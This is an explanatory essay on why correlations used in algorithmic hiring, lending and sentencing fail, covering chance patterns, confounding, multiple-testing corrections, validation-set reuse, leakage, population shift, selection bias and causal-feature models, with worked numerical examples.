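# Spurious Correlations and the Use of Real Ones in Algorithmic Hiring, Lending and Sentencing

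## The two explanations and the kinds of correlation they refer to

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of computer-generated scores to make, or help make, decisions about people. Employers use them to choose whom to interview, lenders use them to approve or refuse credit, and courts use them to inform bail and sentencing decisions. Most of the scores are based on correlations. A program searches the records of past applicants, borrowers or defendants for information that tended to go with a good or bad result, then looks for the same information in a new case.

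Critics of algorithmic hiring, lending and sentencing disagree about what goes wrong. Some hold that many of the correlations the algorithms use are accidents of the data. Others hold that the correlations are real but result from social inequality, and that acting on them causes the harm.

### From a loan application to a refusal

A decision system is a procedure that turns data about a person into a score and the score into an action. Suppose a woman applies for a small loan through a phone app. The lender has records on several thousand earlier borrowers. Each record contains features, which are the pieces of information that will go into the model, such as income or how regularly the person makes calls. It also contains a recorded outcome, which the model will learn to predict. *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (Björkegren and Grissen, 2017) describes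 a South American project in which the recorded outcome was whether a customer fell 15 days behind on a phone bill. The intended outcome, which is what the lender cares about, is ability to repay. The two outcomes can differ, since a customer who pays in full on day 20 is still recorded as having defaulted.

Software then looks for combinations of features that correlated with late payment in the past. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes the model as the resulting set of correlations. The lender runs the new applicant's features through the model and gets a score, such as a 14 percent risk of default.

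To act on a score of 14 percent, the lender needs a threshold, which depends on how much it earns from a repaid loan and loses on a default. If these amounts are *g* and *L*, lending to someone with default risk *p* is profitable on average when (1 − *p*)*g* > *pL*, or *p* < *g*/(*g* + *L*). With a gain of $100 and a loss of $700, the cut-off is 12.5 percent, so the lender refuses the woman. A lender that earned $150 on the same loan would have a cut-off of about 17.6 percent and would accept her.

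The refusal is the action, the last part of the system. Software may issue it automatically, or a bank employee may decide after seeing the score. Whether software or a person decides may matter less for discrimination than it seems, because Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that people might blindly follow a computer's recommendation.

### Bad patterns or bad uses

Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College, places the fault in the model. In a 2020 Mind Matters News interview, *Which Career-Limiting Data Mistake Are YOU Most at Risk For?*, he said that the algorithms that screen job applicants, approve loans and determine prison sentences make errors and show biases because of "a misplaced belief in data-mining", not because of programmers' mistakes or prejudices. Data mining here means searching a large amount of data for patterns without first having a theory of what to expect. Anyone who searches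 enough variables will find some that match the outcome by chance.

In an essay from the same year, Smith described a hiring algorithm that rated programmers more highly if they visited a particular Japanese manga site. Another marked down applicants from all-women's colleges because very few of the company's current engineers had attended one. A lending algorithm treated people who kept their smartphones charged as better risks. Smith grouped all of these with "meaningless patterns" and complained that a computer lacks the common sense to reject them.

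Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst start from models that work. Their law-review article *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) accepts that data mining can find surprisingly useful regularities, but argues that some of these are simply "preexisting patterns of exclusion and inequality". They gave an example in joint testimony to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against job discrimination. According to *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), the company Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors of how soon an employee would quit. Because American cities are racially segregated, this distance can also carry information about race, which makes it a proxy for a protected characteristic (an attribute, such as race or sex, whose use in decisions the law restricts). Evolv knew this and dropped the feature, even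 though its correlation with quitting was real as far as anyone could tell.

Barocas and Selbst recognize that some harmful models are inaccurate. The testimony separates models that are "too good", like the one that uses commuting distance, from models that are "not good enough". The inaccurate models they describe mostly go wrong for reasons other than chance. Past managers may have underrated some workers, or the records may contain too few people from a group for the software to find what predicts success among them.

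Barocas and Selbst, like Smith, use women's colleges as an example. If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of those colleges, software trained on its hiring decisions may learn to reject them too. Smith treats nearly the same pattern as a coincidence. Barocas and Selbst's explanation seems better, because a company that has hired few graduates of women's colleges will show the pattern in its personnel files this year and next, so it doesn't depend on an unlucky sample. Smith is right that the pattern is of little use in predicting who can write software, but I think he gives the wrong reason.

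### Chance, confounded and unstable correlations

"Spurious" is the usual word for a bad correlation. Bell and Wang (2026) explain in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that statisticians use it for a non-causal correlation, which arises by chance or because a third variable affects both of the others. This definition is too coarse for judging a decision system, because non-causal correlations range from worthless to excellent for prediction.

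A chance correlation comes from sampling luck and disappears in new data. Smith created some examples for *AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons you think* (Oxford University Press, 2019). He invented 1,000 people, assigned heart attacks to half of them, and used random numbers for their household spending. The people without heart attacks "spent" more on small appliances and paper products. There would be no reason to expect the same result with new random numbers.

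A confounded correlation arises because a third factor influences both variables. In Bell and Wang's example, the height of the tide varies with the brightness of the night because both depend on the phase of the moon. Shining a floodlight on the beach would not move the sea, but someone who knew only how bright the nights were could forecast the tides fairly well, this year and next. The correlation of 0.99 between annual beer sales and marriages in the United States is probably another case, since a growing population would push up both, though Smith cites it in his interview as an obviously meaningless coincidence.

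The charged smartphone shows how this works in lending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all applicants lead steady lives and half do not. Steady people default 5 percent of the time and the rest 20 percent, so the overall rate is 12.5 percent. Suppose also that 80 percent of steady people keep their phones charged, against 40 percent of the others, and that the battery itself has no effect on repayment. Two thirds of the people with charged phones are then steady, and their default rate is

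(2/3 × 5%) + (1/3 × 20%) = 10%.

Among people with flat batteries, only a quarter are steady, and the default rate is 16.25 percent. A lender with the 12.5 percent cut-off from earlier could make money by accepting the first group and refusing the second. Giving every applicant a charger, however, would not make anyone more likely to repay. The battery can help predict repayment as long as it carries information about the borrower, and causation matters when somebody wants to change the outcome.

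An unstable correlation is real where the data were collected but fails elsewhere or later. In the standard example, from image recognition, people mostly photograph cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so software trained on ordinary photographs can sort the two animals by the colour of the ground, which fails for a cow on sand. A correlation can be both unstable and confounded, since instability describes where it holds and confounding describes why it exists. The battery, for example, would stop predicting repayment if everyone had access to cheap chargers.

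Smith treats the real smartphone pattern as a meaningless correlation, but the closest evidence suggests otherwise. Björkegren and Grissen matched the call and text records of 7,068 telecom customers to their later bill payments. The fifth of customers with the highest predicted risk defaulted 2.8 times as often as the fifth with the lowest. Among customers with credit histories, the models based on phone records beat the credit bureau's on a standard measure, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen payer. The phone models scored 0.61 to 0.76 and the bureau's 0.51 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. The phone models still did better when the researchers trained them on one period and tested them on another. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, found in more than 250,000 observations that simple traces people leave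 on a website predict default at least as well as credit bureau scores.

Neither result supports the battery example in particular, and the telecom's records did not cover charging. Björkegren and Grissen also share some of Smith's worry. They warn that a brute-force search can pick up spurious correlations when data are limited, so they built their roughly 5,500 indicators around behaviour with an intuitive link to repayment, such as whether usage is erratic. Still, a pattern that looks silly can predict well, so its looking silly is only weak evidence that it arose by chance.

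### What researchers mean by "spurious"

Machine-learning researchers rarely use the statistical definition. Bell and Wang searched an academic database for papers containing "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" or "shortcut", and kept the 713 that had at least one citation and a freely available text. They screened a random 200 by hand, found 49 relevant, and added 16 frequently cited works from the bibliographies. They read these 65 closely and worked out a set of grounds on which researchers call a correlation spurious. They then applied that scheme to the other 513 papers, of which 222 were relevant, for a final sample of 287.

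| Ground for objecting | What researchers expect of a model | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | It uses correlations that hold in unseen data | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | It uses correlations relevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | It avoids socially or ethically harmful correlations | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | It uses correlations a human would use for the task | 53 (18%) |

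A paper could count under several headings, and only 12 of the 287, about 4 percent, relied on causation. The exact shares deserve less weight than the range of rationales, because sorting papers by rationale takes judgment and the sample leans toward image and language research, with little about credit or hiring.

The same correlation can meet some of these criteria and fail others. A charged phone has no evident relevance to debt, and few loan officers would think to ask about it, so it fails on relevance and human-likeness. If it still predicts repayment next year, it passes on generalizability. Smith moves from one criterion to another when he observes that a sensible person would laugh at the pattern and concludes that it will not last.

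Harmfulness differs from the other meanings of "spurious" because a harmful correlation can be true. Bell and Wang point to image generators that return women when a user asks for a nurse and men in suits for a CEO. Most nurses are women, and most chief executives of large American companies are men. The objection is to repeating these facts in every picture, and no statistical test can settle it. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), a technical paper on making models reliable, lists gender and race among the "spurious features" that models pick up, in the same passage as image backgrounds and textures. The concern there is a measurable fault, namely systematic errors on minority subgroups. But a reader who sees race listed with image backgrounds could easily conclude that a correlation with race must be a mistake in the data, and that better data would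 remove it.

Confusion also arises in the opposite way, when one name covers different worries. *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*, an earlier paper by Barocas, examines what commentators meant when they accused data mining of discrimination and reports striking inconsistencies among their concerns.

### What better testing can fix

A lender that suspects a chance correlation can easily test for it by setting aside some of its records as a validation set before the search begins, then checking whether the pattern also appears there. A coincidental pattern usually will not. An unstable correlation is harder to detect because a validation set from the same source shares whatever made the pattern hold, so the lender needs records from another place or a later year. The lender has an interest in finding both kinds of fault because it loses money by relying on a pattern that does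 not predict.

If people who live far away really do quit sooner, the correlation between commuting distance and turnover will reappear in each new sample, and a larger sample will only measure it more precisely. An employer who stops using commuting distance, as Evolv did, may predict turnover a little less well. Someone has to decide whether to accept that loss, and the model's accuracy cannot settle the question. Accuracy does not always settle the legal question either. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) notes that courts may find a decision discriminatory even where the prediction behind it is true. Employers can also change the conditions that produce the correlation. Barocas and Selbst suggest more on-the-job training and more family-friendly workplaces, either of which could change who stays.

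Testing can also make a biased model look accurate. Suppose managers have for years rated disabled employees below colleagues who did equally good work. A model trained on those ratings will predict low ratings for disabled applicants, and its predictions will match the validation set because those ratings came from the same managers. In such cases, Barocas and Selbst told the commission, "standard tests of validity will report good performance". The correlation with the recorded outcome is real and stable. The employer could discover that the model misjudges the work itself only by using a measure that did not come from those managers.

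## How chance correlations arise and how they are screened out

Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, said in a talk that the company had used machine learning to find out what its good employees had in common. *Berksons paradox* (2015) quotes him as saying that winning programming contests "was actually a negative factor for performing well on the job", which surprised him. He explained that contest winners are used to producing a solution fast and moving on, while people do better in the job if they go slowly and make sure things are right.

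A blog post, *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good on the job* (2015), attributed the result to Google's own hiring. If interviewers give contests too much weight, they hire some strong contestants who are otherwise mediocre, while applicants without a contest record have to be good at something else. Contest skill can then correlate with worse job performance among the people hired, even if it correlates with better performance among programmers in general. Bartholomew Furrow, a former engineering lead for Google's Code Jam contest, agreed that Google had overrated contests. He added, in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (2017), that the study gave the winner of a major contest the same label as someone who had lost a minor one.

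Norvig later posted a correction in an online discussion. The correlation had appeared in a small initial data set and disappeared when more data came in. He now concluded that anyone who records a lot of rare events will find a chance correlation among them, and can then make up a story to explain it. Hiring can distort correlations in the way the blog post described, but this one was probably due to chance.

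### Why a large search always finds something

Smith regards cases like this as the normal result of data mining. In *The paradox of big data* (2020) he borrows a joke from the physicist Richard Feynman, who said he was amazed to have seen a car with the license plate ARW 357. The chance of seeing that particular plate was tiny, but Feynman was bound to see some plate. Similarly, anyone who searches a large data set will find some pattern, even if the chance of finding that particular one was very small beforehand. A run of ten heads or ten tails has a 9 percent chance of appearing in 100 coin flips and a 62 percent chance in 1,000.

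Smith's example from real research is a study in which the economists Yukun Liu and Aleh Tsyvinski estimated 810 relationships between bitcoin returns and other variables. Of these, 63 were statistically significant at the 10 percent level; random numbers would have produced about 81. Liu and Tsyvinski also reported that internet searches for bitcoin predicted its price. In *Torturing data to predict bitcoin prices*, an excerpt from one of his books, Smith says that he and a colleague tested these predictions on the following year's data and found them useless. One odd correlation, with the shares of cardboard-box makers, lasted through that year.

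Calude and Longo (2016) make the argument mathematically in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, using theorems about order that must appear in any large enough collection. For example, the string 01100110 has no three equal digits that are equally spaced. Adding a 0 at the end puts zeros in positions 1, 5 and 9, and adding a 1 puts ones in positions 3, 6 and 9. Every string of nine binary digits contains such a trio. Van der Waerden's theorem extends this to patterns of any length and any number of symbols, provided the string is long enough, and Ramsey's theorem is a similar result about relations among the members of a set. A big enough database must therefore contain regularities even if it was filled at random. Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and they conclude that the overwhelming majority of correlations are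 spurious.

The theorems guarantee only that a pattern exists somewhere, not that it will pass or fail a test. Suppose a data miner finds zeros in positions 1, 5 and 9, then looks at a second random string. That string must also contain a trio somewhere, but the digits in positions 1, 5 and 9 will match one another only one time in four. A validation set checks whether the same pattern reappears, a kind of test that Calude and Longo do not discuss. They object to the idea that correlations can replace scientific theory, and they say they have no objection to data mining itself.

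Their claim about the majority is also weak because it counts every possible database equally, and almost all possible databases are random noise. They illustrate the claim with file compression, which works by finding regularities. They report that good software shrinks an average file by about 14 percent, whereas the chance of shrinking a random string of 2,048 digits that much is below 1 in 10^82. Ordinary files are evidently very different from typical random strings, and there is no reason to think that loan records resemble random strings either. Pawliuk and Waddell (2019), in *Using Ramsey Theory to Measure Unavoidable Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, use the theorems more practically, calculating how much order must be present anyway and treating only the excess as potentially meaningful.

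### What a second test removes

Smith doubts that testing on new data solves the problem. He points out that among purely random variables, 1 correlation in 20 will be significant at the 5 percent level in the first half of the data, and 1 in 400 will be significant in both halves. An algorithm that searches enough variables will therefore find some correlations that pass both tests.

The arithmetic is right, but its implications for a decision system depend on how many real relationships are in the data. An employer might have 1,000 features on its past hires, of which 10 are truly related to job success. If it tests each at the 5 percent level, an unrelated feature has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the test has 80 percent power, a truly related feature has an 80 percent chance of passing. The employer then uses fresh records to retest the features that passed.

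| Stage | Unrelated features left | Related features left | Share of those left that are related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| After one test | about 50 | 8 | 14% |
| After a second test | about 2.5 | 6.4 | 72% |
| After a third test | about 0.1 | 5.1 | 98% |

An employer who stopped after one test would be relying mostly on noise. Smith told Mind Matters, in *New Book Outlines the Perils of Big (Meaningless) Data*, that the probability of a data-mined pattern being meaningful is "very close to zero", which may be fair for a single test of a very large number of variables. Each new test removes 95 percent of the remaining false findings but only 20 percent of the true ones. With a million features and the same 10 real relationships, two tests would leave about 2,500 false findings, so a search on that scale needs more tests or stricter ones.

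### Stricter thresholds

A significance test produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a correlation at least this strong if the feature had no relationship with the outcome. Testing at the 5 percent level means treating a correlation as significant if its p-value is at most 0.05. INFORMS (2016), the professional society for operations research, describes a widely reported finding that orange cars are more reliable. The finding passed at the 1 percent level but later proved inconclusive because the analysts had misapplied the test. If analysts tested 15 colours at the 1 percent level, there would be about a 14 percent chance of at least one passing by luck.

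The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so the employer's threshold becomes 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. Each of the 990 unrelated features now has a 0.00005 chance of passing, and these chances add up to just under 5 percent. The correction therefore limits the probability of even one false finding (the family-wise error rate). The limit holds even if the features are correlated.

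The Bonferroni threshold also screens out real relationships. A test with 80 percent power at the ordinary threshold has only about 10 percent power at the Bonferroni threshold, so the employer would expect to find one of its 10 useful features. It would need roughly three times as many records to get back to 80 percent power.

In 1995 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a more lenient procedure, which tolerates some false findings as long as they make up a small share of the total:

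1. Rank the features by p-value, from smallest to largest.
2. Choose the share of false findings to tolerate, *q*, such as 5 percent.
3. Give the feature at rank *i* out of *m* a threshold of (*i*/*m*) × *q*.
4. Find the last rank at which the p-value is no larger than its threshold. Accept that feature and all those ranked before it.

With 1,000 features and invented p-values, the top of the list might look like this:

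| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Within threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.00004 | 0.00010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.00017 | 0.00015 | No |
| 4 | 0.00019 | 0.00020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.00060 | 0.00025 | No |

If every later feature also misses its threshold, the employer accepts the first four, including the feature at rank 3, which missed its own threshold. Under Bonferroni, the employer would accept only two.

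The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those accepted. The guarantee applies to the average over many searches, so a single search can do worse, and it requires the tests to be independent or related in certain ways. If the employer had three times as many records, the procedure would find about 9 of the 10 useful features and accept a false one in about every second search. Bonferroni would find 8 and almost never accept a false one. A lender combining hundreds of features can probably tolerate a few useless ones, but Bonferroni would be better for someone about to announce that contest winners make bad employees.

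### Validating a whole model

A lender usually cares more about how well the finished model predicts than about any single feature, so Smith's simulations are more relevant here than his 1-in-400 calculation. He generated random variables, let five of them determine an outcome, and had software build a model by repeatedly adding the most significant variable. He then compared the model's predictions with the outcome, both in the data used to build the model and in fresh data. The table gives the average correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 1 is perfect prediction.

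| Observations used to build the model | 100 candidate variables: same data | 100 candidates: fresh data | 1,000 candidates: same data | 1,000 candidates: fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.884 | 0.280 | 1.000 | 0.097 |
| 100 | 0.780 | 0.478 | 1.000 | 0.245 |
| 500 | 0.674 | 0.618 | 0.911 | 0.400 |
| 1,000 | 0.660 | 0.632 | 0.791 | 0.503 |

With 50 observations and 1,000 candidate variables, the model fit perfectly but was nearly worthless on fresh data. That supports Smith's warning about large searches, but a lender who checked the model on fresh data would see how bad it was. With 1,000 observations and 100 candidates, about half of the variables in the typical model were noise, yet it predicted almost as well as a model that could choose only from the five real variables (0.632 against 0.645). A borrower who lost points because of the noise would still have reason to complain.

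When Smith left out the five real variables, the correlation on fresh data averaged zero. He stresses that some of these useless models still did well on both halves of the data by luck. How often a developer can mistake a lucky model for a useful one depends on the number of models and the size of the validation set.

Suppose a developer has *k* finished models and a validation set of *n* cases, drawn at random from the population in which the lender will use the model. Each model has a true error rate, the share of that whole population it would get wrong, and a measured error rate in the validation set. For one model, the probability that the two differ by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2*n*ε²). Adding this up over all the models gives

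2*k*·exp(−2*n*ε²)

as a limit on the chance that any of them is off by more than ε. With 1,000 models, 10,000 cases and ε = 0.03, the exponent is −18 and the limit is about 0.00003. The developer can pick the best of the thousand and still be almost certain that its measured error is within three percentage points of the truth.

Trying more models requires surprisingly few extra cases. A developer who wants to keep the chance that any measured error rate is off by more than three points below 5 percent needs about 5,900 cases for 1,000 models and about 9,700 for a million. Having few cases is a much bigger problem. An employer that compares 1,000 models on 500 past hires can be confident of the measured error rates only to within about 10 points, which could easily be more than the best model's whole advantage over guessing.

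Harris (2023) makes the same reply in general terms in *External and internal threats to scientific credibility*, a review of one of Smith's books. He writes that the book is arguably too bleak, because tests on out-of-sample data can at least partly correct data-mining errors. Although science, as he cautions, often rewards unwary data miners more than people who double-check results, a lender has more reason to check.

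### When developers reuse the validation set

The bound applies to models that developers fixed in advance. In practice, developers look at the score, change the model and try again. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that once a team modifies a model because of an earlier score, the model depends on the validation data and the usual guarantee no longer applies.

In an extreme case, a developer writes 1,000 programs that guess by coin flip which of 10,000 borrowers in a validation set defaulted. Each gets about half right, with small differences due to luck. The developer reverses the guesses of every program that scored below 50 percent, then lets all 1,000 vote on each borrower. Every program now does slightly better than chance on these borrowers, and the vote combines these small advantages. The combined model scores about 60 percent on the validation set but 50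 percent on other borrowers. Its measured error rate is therefore off by 10 points, although the bound made a discrepancy of even three points almost impossible for the same numbers of models and cases.

According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), the largest error to expect generally grows with √(log *k*/*n*) for models fixed in advance and can grow with √(*k*/*n*) for models that depend on earlier scores. A developer could avoid the problem by using a new validation set for each model, but *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) notes that this usually takes a huge amount of data. At 5,900 cases per model, 1,000 models would need 5.9 million cases. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues devised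 a method for reusing one set safely. Such methods add random noise to the scores or reveal less about them.

Developers are not usually trying to exploit the validation set, and the damage in practice seems to be much smaller than the theory allows. The best evidence comes from Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions. Entrants can submit many times and see their score on a public part of the test data, but their score on a private part, revealed only at the end, decides the winner. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 competitions, one of which had received more than 35,000 submissions. If entrants had been fitting their models to the public part, public scores would have kept rising while private scores stalled, but in most competitions the two rose together. The best submissions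 showed some signs of overfitting, but the effect was typically under one percentage point.

Reusing a test set may cause less overfitting when competitors' models resemble each other, because thousands of submissions then amount to far fewer independent attempts. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) develops this explanation. Overfitting a test set is also harder when models predict one of many classes rather than one of two, so this second protection is weaker in lending and hiring, where the recorded outcome is often yes or no.

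The Kaggle result also does not carry over easily to small data sets. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum, and few employers have that many past hires. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed experiments in which software tried many settings for a model and kept whichever did best on validation data. Among runs in which tuning had found at least some real improvement, choosing by validation score did no harm in about 60 percent. In about 10 percent, the chosen setting did worse on new data than the initial one. Larger data sets reduced the problem, as did repeated cross-validation, in which different parts of the data take turns as the validation set.

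Two papers give more reason for concern about automated searches and detailed feedback. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) studied AI agents that modify themselves and keep the changes that score better. One selection method accepted 71 false improvements even with 10,000 evaluation cases. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) examined benchmarks that report scores on several criteria. The earlier good results are often explained by developers responding mainly to clear improvements, but the paper proves that this gives much less protection as the number of criteria grows. A lender whose software revises its credit model against the same records every night should probably worry more about reuse than the Kaggle results alone would suggest.

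In the Kaggle study, the competitions with large gaps between public and private scores mostly had some other defect. One had a public test set of only 90 cases, and another took all its data from seven people. The largest gap came from a competition whose organizers had not divided the data at random, so the public cases differed systematically from the private ones. Roelofs and colleagues concluded that such differences between datasets may be a more pressing problem than reuse.

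## Correlations that pass validation and fail in use

Developers often validate a model on a random fifth of the records they already have. The training and validation records then come from the same branches and years and reflect the same lending policy, so a pattern that depends on any of these will pass validation.

In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022), Coston, Kawakami and colleagues treat accuracy outside the training environment as part of an algorithm's validity. They note that the sample used to evaluate a model, like the training sample, may misrepresent the target population. This can happen in at least four ways.

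### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a developer builds or tests a model with information that would not be available at the time of the decision. Suppose a lender exports its records after the loans have ended, and one column shows how many reminder letters each borrower received. Defaulters received many, so the column predicts default almost perfectly in both the training and validation data. But new applicants have never received a letter, so the model gives them all a very low risk and the lender approves every one.

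Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields that had adopted machine learning. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. Their broad definition of leakage includes features that the model should not have, such as the reminder letters, and test data that overlap with the training data or come from the wrong population.

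The totals don't measure how common leakage is, because the list includes only papers in which somebody found errors. Among the reviews on it that give the number of papers checked, the error rate varies widely. One in neuroimaging found problems in 18 of 122 papers, and one in law found them in 156 of 171. Those 156 make up nearly a quarter of the 648. The list covers research papers, and commercial credit or hiring models may be better or worse.

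Peer review offers limited protection against leakage. A 2020 cancer study in *Nature* had more than 600 citations before anyone discovered its leakage, according to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*. Kapoor and Narayanan also examined four papers reporting that complex models predicted civil war better than logistic regression, a much older method. One team had used features that were proxies for the outcome. Another had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, which let information pass between them. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better in any of the four cases. They say that nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers. A rejected applicant who knows only that a model is "90 percent accurate" has even less information with which to judge it.

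### A change of population or period

A model can also fail because the people it scores have changed. In the invented phone-battery example, half of all applicants led steady lives, and those with charged phones defaulted 10 percent of the time. Suppose the lender expands to a city where only a fifth of applicants lead steady lives, and nothing else is different. Only a third of the people with charged phones are now steady, so their default rate is

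(1/3 × 5%) + (2/3 × 20%) = 15%.

The correlation still holds, since people with flat batteries default even more often, about 19 percent of the time. But the model still assigns a 10 percent risk to anyone with a charged phone, which is below the lender's 12.5 percent cut-off. With the same $100 gain and $700 loss as before, the lender expects to make $20 on the average loan to this group and instead loses $20. A validation set from the first city would have shown the 10 percent figure to be exactly right.

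A model can fail in use even when only the record-keeping changes. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. In 2008 a new clinical information system changed how staff recorded measurements, and the predictions became significantly worse. The models held up surprisingly well when the researchers grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity. A lender's model could have a similar problem if the lender redesigns its application form.

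Organizations that buy a model are especially exposed to this failure. Liu, Raji and colleagues point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) that developers usually build models for a population, task or environment other than the buyer's, so the buyer cannot rely on the vendor's performance figures. They cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals use to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In outside tests, it missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients.

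### Patterns created by earlier decisions

In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One program produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma were at lower risk than other patients.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the rule reflected a true pattern. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that followed the rule and sent these patients home would have removed the treatment that kept their death rate low.

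The records could be used to estimate

P(death | asthma, usual hospital care),

but the admission decision depended on

P(death | asthma, treatment at home).

According to Nastl and Hardt, the data came entirely from inpatients, at 78 hospitals, so they contained no pneumonia patients treated at home.

Validation did not reveal the problem either. Caruana and colleagues took one of the original datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained new models on 9,847 of them. On the other 4,352, their best model scored about 0.86 on the same measure as the phone-based credit models, where 0.5 is chance. It had also learned to treat asthma as protective. The asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so the pattern held there too. Correcting it would make the model safer for admission decisions but, if anything, lower its test score.

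People caught the error because they could read the rule and knew it made no medical sense. The original researchers had also trained neural networks, which on one dataset scored 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. They decided against using the networks on patients because, although they could have fixed the asthma problem, they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. The 2015 model graphs each feature's effect separately, so a doctor can set the asthma effect to zero or make it positive. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

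Caruana later qualified this point in his slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), which describe the unrepaired model as correct for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how patients will fare under the care they normally get, and asthma patients do fare better under that care. Whether the correlation is useful or dangerous therefore depends on the decision it informs.

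Something similar could easily happen in lending. Suppose a bank has always required self-employed borrowers to find a co-signer, who pays if the borrower cannot. Its records will show few defaults among the self-employed. If the co-signers are not in the data, a model may treat self-employment as a sign of low risk, and the bank may conclude that it can drop the requirement.

### Missing outcomes for people who were rejected

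A lender does not normally learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its training and validation data contain only people it accepted. But the model will have to score everyone who applies.

Suppose 1,000 people without a credit history apply for loans. Loan officers interview them and accept the 200 who seem most reliable, of whom 16 default. Of the 800 they refuse, 200 would have defaulted. The officers' impressions never enter the database, so a model trained on it learns that people without a credit history have an 8 percent risk of default, and the validation set shows the same rate. If the lender replaces the interviews with the model, it will accept all such applicants, and 21.6 percent of them will default.

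The lender will at least notice that mistake, because the defaults will appear in its accounts. The opposite mistake can last indefinitely, because a lender that wrongly refuses everyone in a group as too risky never learns whether they would have repaid. Similarly, an employer has performance ratings only for the people it hired, which is the 2015 blog post's proposed explanation for Google's result about contest winners.

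An earlier rule can also leave an entire group out of the training data. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical state that replaces its minimum driving age of 16 with a model that predicts accidents. The model has to make predictions for people under 16, but its training data include none of them.

The most direct remedy is to accept some applicants at random. In the example, a loan to a randomly chosen applicant without a credit history would lose about $73 on average. Lending to 200 of them would cost roughly $14,600 and let the lender estimate the group's default rate to within about six percentage points. A bank may find that price reasonable, but a court could hardly release defendants at random to improve its data.

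### Restricting models to causal features

Some researchers propose using only features that cause the outcome. They argue that if low income makes people miss payments in one city, it should do so in another, whereas a charged phone may stop predicting repayment. Nastl and Hardt tested this idea on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

The researchers divided each dataset into domains, such as regions or schools, trained models on some and tested them on another. For example, they trained models to predict high or low income using data from all of the United States except New England, then tested them on New England. For each task, they used existing research to list the features that almost certainly influence the outcome, and made a longer list of those that arguably do. They compared models limited to either list with models that used every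 available feature, training about 42,000 models in all.

In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature were the most accurate in both the old and the new domains, within the margin of error. The strictly causal models often did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone. Their accuracy clearly dropped less in the new domain in only one task, hospital mortality, where they simply predicted the majority outcome. Five tasks had features that were consequences of the outcome, such as working hours when predicting unemployment, and in all five, adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain.

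Nastl and Hardt do not think their results refute the theory. Under the theory, a causal model has the smallest worst-case error when the other features can change by any amount, the data include every direct cause, and the causal mechanism stays the same. Their results suggest that ordinary datasets about people rarely meet those conditions.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the datasets and found that many of the supposedly causal features had the least stable relationships with the outcome, while many non-causal features barely shifted. They infer that Nastl and Hardt had misclassified some features or that unmeasured factors were interfering. They also ran a simulation with one causal feature and several non-causal ones. The model with all the features performed better when the relationships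 stayed the same, but the model with only the causal feature performed better when the non-causal relationships reversed direction in the test data.

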